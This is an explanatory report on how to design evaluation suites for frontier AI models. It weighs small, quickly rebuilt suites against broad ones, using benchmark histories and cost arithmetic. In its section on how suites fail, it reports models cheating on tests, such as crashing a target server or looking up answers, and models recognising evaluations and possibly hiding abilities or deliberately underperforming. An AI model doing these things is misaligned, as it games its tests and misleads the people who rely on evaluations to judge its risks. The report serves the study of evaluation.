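# Simple or comprehensive: how to design evaluation suites for frontier AI models

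## What an evaluation suite is made of and how it fails

An evaluation suite is a set of tests, run and reported together, that people use to judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do and what risks it poses. Developers use suites to check whether a new model improves on the last one, customers use them to choose between products, and government institutes use them to look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Most suites contain several benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard test that consists of a collection of tasks, a way of running them and a way of scoring them. A task is a single problem, anything from a one-line question to a project that would take a person days. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses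 "evaluation" for what many others call a benchmark.

Designers can replace a small suite quickly when it fails. A broad suite covers more capabilities and dangers, but it costs more to run, repair and replace. This tradeoff matters more because many suites do not last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from solving 23.3% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, to 80.3% in eight months.

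### One coding task from start to finish

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2024, comes from a bug in Django, free Python software for building websites. Django's login function queried the database for a user even when the caller supplied no username. The fix was two lines of code that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how such a task works. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, pairs problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the code changes that resolved them. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of these pairs, with three engineers reviewing each, and kept 500. In the Django task, a model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to fix the problem.

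A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. With a scaffold, the model can search Django's files for the login function, read it, edit it and run the result. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. A score therefore describes a model and a scaffold together. Picking a good scaffold is part of elicitation, the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance.

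A model may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so evaluators often run several attempts and must then choose what to count. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that every attempt succeeds is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three attempts, these chances are 98% and 42%. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends counting at least one success for tools where one working answer is enough, and success on every attempt for products whose users expect consistent quality.

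The grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. Here it is a program that runs two groups of software tests, which the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The second group passed before the repair and should still pass, to check that the repair broke nothing else. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes. Benchmarks without such clear outcomes use an answer key, a human expert or a second AI model with written criteria. Anthropic notes that programs are fast and cheap but can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Human graders are slow and expensive, and model graders need regular checks against human judgement.

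The score is the share of tasks that the model solved, so 400 successes out of 500 make 80%. Evaluators have some discretion over which tasks to count. Epoch AI found that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks when it tested two of its 2025 models, because OpenAI could not get the software environments for the rest to work. Small differences between scores may also be noise. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the average ranged from 74% to 80%, which was not a statistically significant spread with so few questions. A percentage also has to be compared with something, usually a human baseline, meaning the measured performance or working time of people on the same tasks.

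Finally, somebody may combine the score with results from other benchmarks into a single number, called a capability index. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis publishes one for coding. In June 2026 it removed SWE-Bench Pro from the index, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records, and replaced it with a benchmark named DeepSWE. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that replacing this one benchmark raised OpenAI's Codex scaffold running GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, moving it ahead of a rival from Anthropic at 73.

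### What "simple" can mean

People who call for simple suites may want few tasks, short tasks, automatic grading, few software dependencies, a single reported number or a short rebuild time (the time needed to replace a test that has failed with one that works). Suites often have some of these properties but not others.

A benchmark can have fewer tasks and still be more complex, as the two versions of OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, show. The first version has 361 tasks, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation, and Epoch AI's *OSWorld* puts most of them at a few minutes of human work. The successor has only 108 tasks, but half of them take people about an hour and a half or more, according to Snorkel AI, a data company that has published an account of the benchmark. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* also lists an average of 27 scoring checkpoints per task, and the benchmark's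 builders run their own copies of 31 websites. The first version has a complication too, because about a tenth of its tasks rely on live web pages that their owners can change at any time.

An evaluation that reports a single score can take person-years of work to build and still give misleading results. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) measures social stereotyping in a model's answers and reports a bias score between −1 and 1. Building it took about two person-years, spread across eight people and six months, according to Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023). One of the company's best engineers then needed an uninterrupted week to get it running. At first, some of Anthropic's models scored 0, which suggested no bias, because they were not answering the questions.

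A broad benchmark can be simple to run. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from mathematics to law, but every task is a multiple-choice question graded against an answer key, and the result is one percentage. BIG-bench is also broad, with 204 tests contributed by more than 450 authors, but Anthropic found it so hard to install, run and interpret that the company gave up after one trial. The variety of its code seems to have caused these problems more than the variety of its subjects.

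How easy an evaluation is to run also has little to do with how easy it is to rebuild. GPQA-Diamond needs almost no software, only a prompt, a question and four possible answers. But its questions came from scientists who also tried out each other's work, a process that Greg Burnham, Epoch AI's head of benchmarking, describes as expensive and high-effort in the organisation's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. SWE-bench Verified is graded automatically, but engineers first had to read every problem three times. In all these cases, the amount of expert labour in each task, and how much of it a replacement would need again, is a better guide to rebuild time than the number of tasks.

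### How suites fail

The most familiar failure is saturation, when the best models' scores are too close together near the top for the test to distinguish them. SWE-bench Verified was nearly saturated when its leading score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examines the pattern systematically. Saturation ends a test's useful life, the period when it still gives information about the newest models. Other failures can end it sooner, sometimes without visibly changing the scores.

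Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. For example, when OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 the Django task's identification number and a fragment of the problem report, the model named the right file and function and wrote out the missing condition from memory.

Tasks and graders can also be faulty, as when a SWE-Bench Pro task asks for one space and its hidden test expects two.

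Cheating means raising a score by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They found that in at least 4.8% of the records from one cybersecurity benchmark, a model had succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. They class looking up answers online during a test as "solution contamination", but this report counts it as cheating because the model does it during the attempt, not in training. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time.

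A suite also becomes less reliable as the software around it changes. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examines the code of 27 safety benchmarks, 21 of which depend on OpenAI's programming library. After a major update to that library, six of the 21 had compatibility faults. Two evaluators independently repaired them in quite different ways, and those differences may alter the results.

An evaluation can also fail because a model recognises the test and behaves differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that frontier models can already tell evaluations from real use with high reliability. A model that does so might hide an ability or act more safely than it otherwise would. Reading the model's written reasoning only partly helps, because a model may recognise a test without any sign of it there, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,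 Evaluation and Science warns.

These failures distort scores in different directions. Contamination and cheating raise them, while a faulty grader usually lowers them, though a lax one lets incomplete work through. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Many of the benchmark's hidden tests require details that the problem report omits, and a model trained on the original fix has already seen them. Contamination can therefore offset a faulty grader, and a model with clean training data may score lower than an equally skilled model with contaminated data.

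### Four uses of a suite

How much this matters depends on what the results are for. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that much of the confusion about benchmarks comes from treating different purposes as interchangeable. Four purposes recur in the debate over suite design.

A test used to compare models needs to last only as long as the comparison, which is less than other uses require. It must grade every model the same way, and it usually needs one standard scaffold. A fault that affects all models equally does little harm to the comparison, but contamination can ruin the ranking because developers train on different data.

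Tracking progress over years requires a test that stays the same while the models change. OSWorld's maintainers rewrote most of its task instructions in one large update and changed about a tenth of them afterwards, so Epoch AI considers results from different dates hard to compare. Each correction may well have improved the test, but it also made long-term progress harder to track.

Someone looking for weaknesses in a model needs detailed results more than a total score. Anthropic advises product teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on failures they have seen, because early changes to a product have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. A saturated test, which the model nearly always passes, can still be useful here, because a sudden drop in its score means that a recent change has broken something.

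An evaluation suite is hardest to use when it must support a decision about danger. OpenAI uses evaluation results in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it decides whether a model is safe to release. Such decisions often call for a rule-out evaluation, a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A low score counts as evidence only if the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities well, the tasks covered the likely routes to harm, and the model did not deliberately underperform. A standard scaffold is sensible for comparing models but may understate what a determined user could get out of one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI uses 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty, plus simulations of complete attacks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*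 acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective but recommends them to evaluators short of time, expertise or money.

Few authors argue for purely small or purely broad suites. Burnham wants smaller benchmarks that developers release early to test ideas, but in the same conversation with Epoch AI he praises GPQA, whose costly preparation kept it useful for about two years. El Filali and Bedar advise teams to start with a small, imperfect suite and develop it into a structured one as the system matures. In 2023 Anthropic urged governments to fund one high-quality evaluation rather than ten poorer ones, which supports having fewer tests but not quick or cheap ones. The cases for small suites, broad suites and suites with replaceable parts therefore combine what different builders and users of evaluations have argued and done, and some of the same people support more than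 one.

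## The case for small suites that can be rebuilt quickly

Much of the case for small suites comes from people who tried to use large ones. In October 2023 Anthropic described its attempts to use BIG-bench and Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), two suites that outsiders had built. The account is dated, because models then mostly answered short questions and AI agents could probably now do much of the engineering that delayed the company. But slow engineering caused only some of the trouble.

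### Two large suites at Anthropic

BIG-bench took even more work to install than the bias test BBQ. Anthropic then struggled to run all 204 tests on its models in a reasonable time, and speeding them up would have meant rewriting the code to suit the company's systems. Its engineers also found bugs, including one in BBQ-lite, the suite's variant of BBQ. The company realised that it would have to build BBQ itself only after finding that bug.

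A smaller selection might have solved these problems, but nobody at Anthropic knew which tasks to keep. Finding the most important and representative ones would have required running all 204, checking the results and analysing them at length. Four months after BIG-bench came out, other researchers published BIG-bench Hard, a subset of 23 difficult tasks, but by then Anthropic had begun work on the full suite.

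HELM needed almost no engineering from Anthropic, because its developers ran the tests on the company's models themselves. But HELM prompted every company's models in the same way, without the labels for human and assistant turns that Anthropic used when training Claude. As a result, Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers, and Anthropic thought HELM's scores misrepresented the model. Results for a new model could also take months, because volunteers led by a university did the work.

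Faster engineering would shorten the installation and the wait, but it would not show which of 204 tests matter or produce a prompt that is fair to every developer's models. Simple tests have faults of this kind too. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Anthropic found that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change accuracy by about 5%. But one engineer can find and fix such a fault in a simple test.

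### Why researchers adopt some tests and drop others

Jason Wei, who was a researcher at OpenAI in 2024 and had built two fairly popular benchmarks, came to similar conclusions about HELM and BIG-bench. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei calls a test successful if breakthrough papers use it and researchers trust it. He praises the first version of HELM as a great effort but says it had "way too many metrics and subsets", and he cannot think of any great test without a single-number result. He calls BIG-bench "a great pain to run". Some of its tests measured the probability a model assigned to given answers and others graded text the model wrote, so they needed different software. Wei believes this is why few people adopted BIG-bench, even though it provided a lot of information.

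BIG-bench Hard, one of Wei's own two benchmarks, has 23 of the full BIG-bench's 204 tasks. The full set had put users off, but the smaller one was easy to run, and the developers of Claude, Gemini and Llama all used it. Yet Wei does not rank it among the best tests either. Some of its tasks asked models to recommend films or close brackets correctly, and researchers couldn't conclude much about a model's intelligence from a good score on those.

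But Wei also argues that a good test should have at least 1,000 examples, because with fewer the score jumps around and researchers stop trusting it. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a score of 50%, that is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 tasks and 14 points with 50. A suite of 50 tasks can therefore reveal a large jump between models, but not a 5-point improvement.

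A test with a thousand short questions and an answer key is still cheap to run, unlike one with a thousand day-long projects. Wei defends tests that are simple to run and explain, but also wants them to last. In the post, Wei lists early saturation as a mistake and accepts AI-written tests for quick experiments, but warns against relying on them for anything meant to last.

### Upkeep and retirement

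People who build commercial products are more willing to throw tests away. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to test AI products, and Husain ranks graders by how much work they take in *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025). Simple rules in code, such as a check that a reply has the required format, and comparisons with a known correct answer take the least. AI models that grade other models' work take the most, because each needs more than 100 examples labelled by people, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, product managers and subject experts. Husain would use them only for failures that persist after the team has fixed the obvious problems.

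This upkeep grows as a suite covers more types of failure. In *AI Evals*, their longer guide, Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each type of failure that a model will grade. A suite covering ten such types would need 1,000 to 2,000 labels before its results could be trusted. As a minimal alternative, they suggest that one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change to the product.

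The guide also recommends weighing the cost of each test against the information it provides. If the product always passes a test, the team should run it less often or retire it, starting with tests that use expensive model graders. Old and new scores may then no longer be comparable, which the guide accepts ("That is ok!"). A company can track its long-term progress through revenue or the number of customers who leave. Researchers who want to know how much AI models have improved since last year have no obvious equivalent, so the advice is less useful to them.

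Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher whom Willison (2025) quotes, would also keep adjusting a test whenever its scores contradict a skilled human judge. If the judge finds one system clearly better than another, the test should score it clearly higher, and if the two perform about equally, their scores should be similar. This is practical for a team that can change its test in an afternoon. But it requires a judge who can tell which system is better, and that becomes harder as the systems approach or pass the judge's skill.

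### Cost per useful month and time without a test

The economic argument for small suites concerns the cost per useful month. If a suite costs *B* to build and *m* per month to maintain, and stays useful for *L* months, its cost per useful month is *B*/*L* + *m*. If builders start on a replacement only when the old suite fails, and the work takes *R* months, they have no working test for *R*/(*L* + *R*) of the time. The figures below are invented to illustrate both formulas.

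| | Small suite | Large suite |
|---|---|---|
| Build cost | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Monthly upkeep | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Useful life | 4 months | 18 months |
| Cost per useful month | $6,000 | about $19,700 |
| Rebuild time | half a month | 12 months |
| Share of time without a working test | about 11% | 40% |

The small suite fails more than four times as often but costs less than a third as much per useful month. It would lose that advantage only if it failed within about five weeks. The large suite would have to last 100 months, more than eight years, to bring its monthly cost down to $6,000.

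Both rebuild times are assumptions, but neither is far-fetched. BBQ alone took half a year to build. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its models could write multiple-choice tests in minutes, compared with days or months for people, and it has since released Bloom, a tool that automates writing tests for chosen behaviours. In 2023 people still had to check the questions, and the models could introduce their own biases and fabrications, so finishing a test took longer than writing it.

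Faster AI progress makes the gaps worse. At AI Engineer's 2025 conference, Joel Becker of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said that benchmarks increasingly go from informative to saturated quickly. If both suites in the example lasted half as long, the small one would be unusable 20% of the time and the large one 57%.

If builders started the 12-month rebuild six months before the large suite failed, the share of time without a test would fall from 40% to 25%, but they would have to predict when the old suite will fail and write tasks hard enough for models that do not exist yet. The calculation also treats the large suite as failing all at once, but some of its benchmarks would probably outlast others.

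A more serious weakness is that the example fixes each suite's useful life in advance. Builders can often make a suite last longer by working more carefully, as GPQA did. If spending another $20,000 on the small suite extended its life from four months to twelve, its monthly cost would fall from $6,000 to about $4,300. The formula supports cheap construction only where extra care would add little to a suite's life.

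### One task, two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study with about the smallest design possible, a single task. The aim was to measure how much AI models speed up researchers. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script run faster. The script was for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model.

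People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR presents the result as a trial of the method, in an unpolished note that received less review than its main research.

The design avoids a problem that had damaged METR's previous work. A METR study using data from February to June 2025 found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger follow-up, begun in August 2025, gave unreliable results, mainly because many more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The people most enthusiastic about AI were therefore probably missing from the data, which would make AI's benefit look too small. METR had also cut the pay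 from $150 an hour to $50, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure. METR (2026) also noted that some developers chose different kinds of task when they had AI agents to help.

In the new pilot, every participant has an AI model and is assigned the task. METR could presumably repeat the pilot for the next model without designing anything new, as long as the task still leaves room for improvement. But because no group works without AI, the pilot can measure only the gain from one model to another, not how much either model speeds people up compared with working without one.

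A single task also cannot show how the result would vary with other work. Shortening a script's running time has a clear numerical goal, and a model that helps greatly with that may help much less with choosing a research question. Testing more people would make the 1.8 figure more precise only for this script. *Modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis of METR's original 2025 study, estimates that if the effect varied between studies as much as it does in medical and economic trials, repeats could find anything from −55% to +193%, where a positive figure is a slowdown. That range depends on the borrowed assumption, but it is a reason not to treat one study's speed-up as a general fact about a model.

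More tasks would help, but they would cost more. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000 for every new model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in fields such as AI research. The $10,000 figure implies a rate of $200 an hour. At that rate, 50 tasks as long as METR's would cost $80,000 per model with only one person on each.

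METR also uses small sets of tasks when it examines models before release. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. One task was a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In an assessment of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, published earlier that month, METR (2026) again ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on other evidence, including scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An outside evaluator can keep its own suite small when another party has already run a very large one, but it then depends on that party's results.

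### What cheap tests leave out

Evaluators who prefer cheap tests may favour abilities that are cheap to test. Coding is the clearest example, because a program can check whether the code works. METR examined solutions that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed all the tests. Its *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. The automatic grader measured something narrower than whether the agents' work was good enough to use, which is what many readers wanted to know.

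Replacing human graders with an AI model can cause a similar error, and may do so just when a new model arrives. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a benchmark of freelance work, such as floor plans and 3D models, in which people judge whether a client would accept the result. To save money, the organisation built an AI judge that opens and inspects the files as a client would. It set the judge's threshold so that the acceptance rate for four earlier AI models matched the human judges' rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted far too much work from the two newest models. One picture that could mislead a hasty grader was an attractive image that GPT-5.5 had made with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model.

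Work that depends on judgement is harder still to test cheaply. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had added more open-ended tasks to its tests, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that requires judgement than on coding. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A suite of only automatically graded tasks would have missed this difference and made the models look more capable overall.

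Adding more cheap tests does not necessarily fix the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. Tasks from one workplace revealed a shortfall that the index had not. This supports the claim that a focused test can be more useful than a broad score, but the test was useful because it applied a demanding standard drawn from real work, which is hard to produce cheaply.

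The cost formula leaves all of this out because it gives every month of a working test the same value. Suppose the large suite in the earlier example covers ten abilities and the small one covers one. The large suite then costs about $1,970 per ability each month, against $6,000 for the small one. It is the better purchase if its results are worth more than about 3.3 times as much as the small suite's. Ten benchmarks that each cover a different danger would probably be worth that much, but ten that mostly measure the same thing would not.

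The value of a test also depends on what could happen if nobody runs it. The large suite costs about $13,700 more per month. If its extra coverage had a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of preventing a $20 million loss, the expected saving would be $20,000, more than the added cost. Husain and Shankar advise product teams to write tests for errors they have found instead of errors they imagine, which is sensible when the company can fix the mistake, such as a wrongly cancelled order. But when an AI model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators have to test for the harm before anyone has seen it happen.

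## The case for suites that cover many capabilities and risks

To test for harms that nobody has seen yet, evaluators need a list of what a model might do well or badly. Stanford University's HELM was the first full attempt to write such a list before choosing the tests. The models it covered are long out of date, but advocates of broad suites still use much of its reasoning.

### HELM's grid

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that people use the same language model for many tasks, such as answering questions, summarising news and detecting abusive comments, and want it to be fair and reliable as well as accurate. Most benchmarks at the time reported accuracy alone. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues designed HELM to ensure that "metrics beyond accuracy don't fall to the wayside".

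HELM arranges its tests in a grid. Each row is a scenario, which combines a task, a type of text and a language, such as judging whether an English film review is positive. Each column is a property. Besides accuracy, HELM measured calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness (whether it still performs well when the text contains typos or similar changes), fairness (whether it performs equally well across dialects, for example), bias, toxicity and efficiency. With 16 core scenarios and seven properties, the grid had 112 cells, and HELM measured 98 of them. Another 26 scenarios tested particular skills and risks, including reasoning and disinformation.

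Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had none in common. HELM tested 30 models on the same scenarios under the same conditions, which raised the average to 96.0%.

The team also listed what the grid left out, including medical and financial text, languages other than English, and the use of models for spam and fraud. Without such a plan, readers can't easily tell which abilities a collection of tests leaves unexamined. A year later, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a smaller successor, filled some of these gaps by adding medicine, law and translation.

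They called the original "comprehensive…but quite heavyweight", and HELM Lite left safety to a separate benchmark. It also dropped the robustness and fairness tests, because their results had closely followed accuracy. This weakens the original argument, since those tests were a large part of the reason for having a grid. But there were some large exceptions that accuracy alone would not have revealed. On questions about books and film scripts, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the team introduced changes such as typos.

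HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Volunteers look after the code, but Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new results on the leaderboards and warns that some scenarios may break as outside software changes.

### BIG-bench's many contributors

BIG-bench got its breadth from an open call for contributions instead of a plan. An open call can turn up tests that a small team would never think of, but the resulting collection of 204 tests doesn't show what is missing.

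Most of this breadth was lost in practice because researchers preferred the 23 tasks of BIG-bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules for choosing them. The rules excluded any task that had more than three parts, fewer than 103 examples or no human baseline, and any that a program could not grade by multiple choice or exact match. They also excluded tasks on which a model had already beaten the average person. Abilities that were hard to grade this way were therefore left out, however important they were.

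By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on BIG-bench Hard, and it had disappeared from reports on new models, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). Some tasks were easier than they looked. Thirteen of the 23 offered five or fewer possible answers, so a model could score fairly well by guessing. In a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, the answer was a triangle whenever three of the commands drew lines. Kazemi's team replaced all 23 tasks with harder ones that test similar skills.

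The old tasks covered skills as different as humour, arithmetic and causal reasoning, but the whole set still became saturated and stopped being useful within about three years.

### Uneven abilities and correlated scores

The main argument for breadth is that a model's strength in one area does not show how well it will do in another. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model in HELM and won more than 90% of its comparisons with other models. But it scored only 40.8% at deciding which studies belonged in a research review, while several weaker models scored 97.5%. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose a model for that task would have chosen badly.

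Some unevenness comes from the test, though, as Anthropic suspected of Claude's scores on HELM. Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, when each possible answer appeared in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, not much better than guessing, when the answers appeared together as in an exam.

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This gap is surprisingly small if different subjects require separate abilities. But a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in one ranking unexplained by the other (1 − 0.68² ≈ 0.54). Epoch AI also warns that including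 models released years apart inflates the correlations, because a new model beats a very old one at almost anything.

Researchers use principal component analysis to judge whether a whole suite is broad or repetitive. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the amounts of variation that these sums account for, the effective number of dimensions is

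*d* = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Ten perfectly correlated benchmarks count as one independent benchmark, and ten uncorrelated benchmarks count as ten. If every pair among *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the formula becomes *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²). With *r* at 0.73, ten benchmarks count as about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred count as only about 1.9. Adding a single uncorrelated test to the first ten would bring the total to about 2.1, adding more breadth than 90 more tests of the same kind.

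Real suites can be this repetitive. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied the measure to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked thousands of models on six benchmarks, and got 1.7. Scores on two of the six, BIG-bench Hard and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), had a correlation of 0.96, although the first tests reasoning and the second covers 14 academic subjects.

Labels are a poor guide to a benchmark's breadth because they can overstate or understate it. A benchmark of how well models call software functions lists 20 categories, but these behave like seven groups, partly because a model that can call functions in Python can usually do so in Java too. BigCodeBench has only one label, practical coding, but contains eight or nine statistically significant dimensions. Sha and Zhao conclude that differences in how tasks are built add more breadth than differences in topic.

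Other analyses also find one dominant general factor, but their estimates of its strength differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half, based on the data behind its capability index. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Models may have begun to specialise, but Krakauer's last group contains only four of them. Some of the tests were also approaching saturation, where scores are so close together that much of the remaining difference is noise.

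The result depends heavily on which models a study includes. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor is often a proxy for model size, since large models beat small ones at nearly everything. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 within a selected group of 188.

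Suites look broader when the comparison leaves out weak models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) found 2.1 effective dimensions in 12 benchmarks across all models and 4.8 among the stronger half. A more varied set of 31 benchmarks, including writing, images and agent work, had about seven. These counts come from one independent researcher, and noise probably accounts for some of the extra dimensions. Still, they suggest that variety adds breadth, though much less than the number of benchmarks would imply.

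All of these studies can find only the dimensions that existing benchmarks test. The evaluation project ADELE attributes some of the disagreement to benchmark collections that lack coverage and diversity. If most benchmarks require short answers that a program can check, a general factor may partly reflect skill at that format.

A few dissimilar benchmarks would probably rank models overall nearly as well as a large suite. They are much less reliable for finding models that are unusually strong or weak in one field. The model with the best average on the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked 441st of 4,576 in maths. That is still in the top tenth, but a buyer who needed maths had 440 better choices. Similarly, Epoch AI acknowledges that its own index may give a low score to a specialised model that is excellent in its field. A rule-out evaluation has to identify such a model when its field is a dangerous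 one.

Most of the evidence for a general factor also concerns capabilities, and HELM's results suggest that harms do not follow accuracy in the same way. On average, toxicity had almost no correlation with the other properties. The most toxic model was among the three with the least gender bias. On the stereotyping test BBQ, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to ambiguous questions leaned towards common social prejudices. Those models are obsolete, and newer ones may behave differently. But a designer with ten capability tests will probably learn more from a first test of a separate risk than from an eleventh capability test.

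### Training towards the test

Breadth may also make it harder for developers to train towards a test. Liang and colleagues quote the maxim "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" when discussing HELM's limits. If a suite measures one kind of task, a developer can raise the score with training data for that task alone. Raising the score on hundreds of different tasks would take far more data, and the resulting model would at least be good at all of them.

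How much this matters depends on why scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, performance on all tasks depends on a single underlying ability, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want many abilities and developers work on each of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

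In the deep world, a narrow test is fairly safe to rely on, because training that really improved a model's score would improve its other abilities too. The main danger would be memorised answers. In the contingent world, a developer can improve a model on a narrow test while it stays weak elsewhere, so a broad suite is much more valuable.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After it removed the general factor, a weaker pattern remained, in which some models did well at operating computers and completing office tasks but worse at vision and advanced maths. The five models that showed this pattern most strongly were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which fits the company's focus on coding agents. Epoch AI calls the pattern only borderline significant, and the models are from 2024 and 2025.

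Even if abilities are separate, a broad suite does not deter a developer that has the resources to train for all of it. Google's table of results for Gemini 3 showed the model leading on 19 benchmarks. Public answers make the problem worse, because ten test sets are not much harder to download than one. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models that researchers deliberately trained on the test sets of all ten HELM Lite scenarios.

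Breadth protects a suite best when the suite includes tasks that developers have not seen and did not expect. Epoch AI proposes checking whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

### When simple tasks stop being hard

More recently, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argued that the recipe behind tests such as GPQA is "obsolete", because models have saturated so many of the tests that follow it. In that recipe, the tasks are text only, experts can do them within several hours, the answers are easy to grade, and experts do better than models. Designers now have to give up at least one of these four elements, and the new tests take "more time and money" to create.

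Of the options, moving beyond text-only questions takes the least work. Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and asked models which step in the manual first used each part. The best models were right about 40% of the time, while people seemed to need well under half an hour. The answers are still easy to grade, and the article suggests that one person could make an interesting test of this kind in a week. But the designer has to produce and check images as well as questions, and Epoch AI did not collect a strong human baseline for this test.

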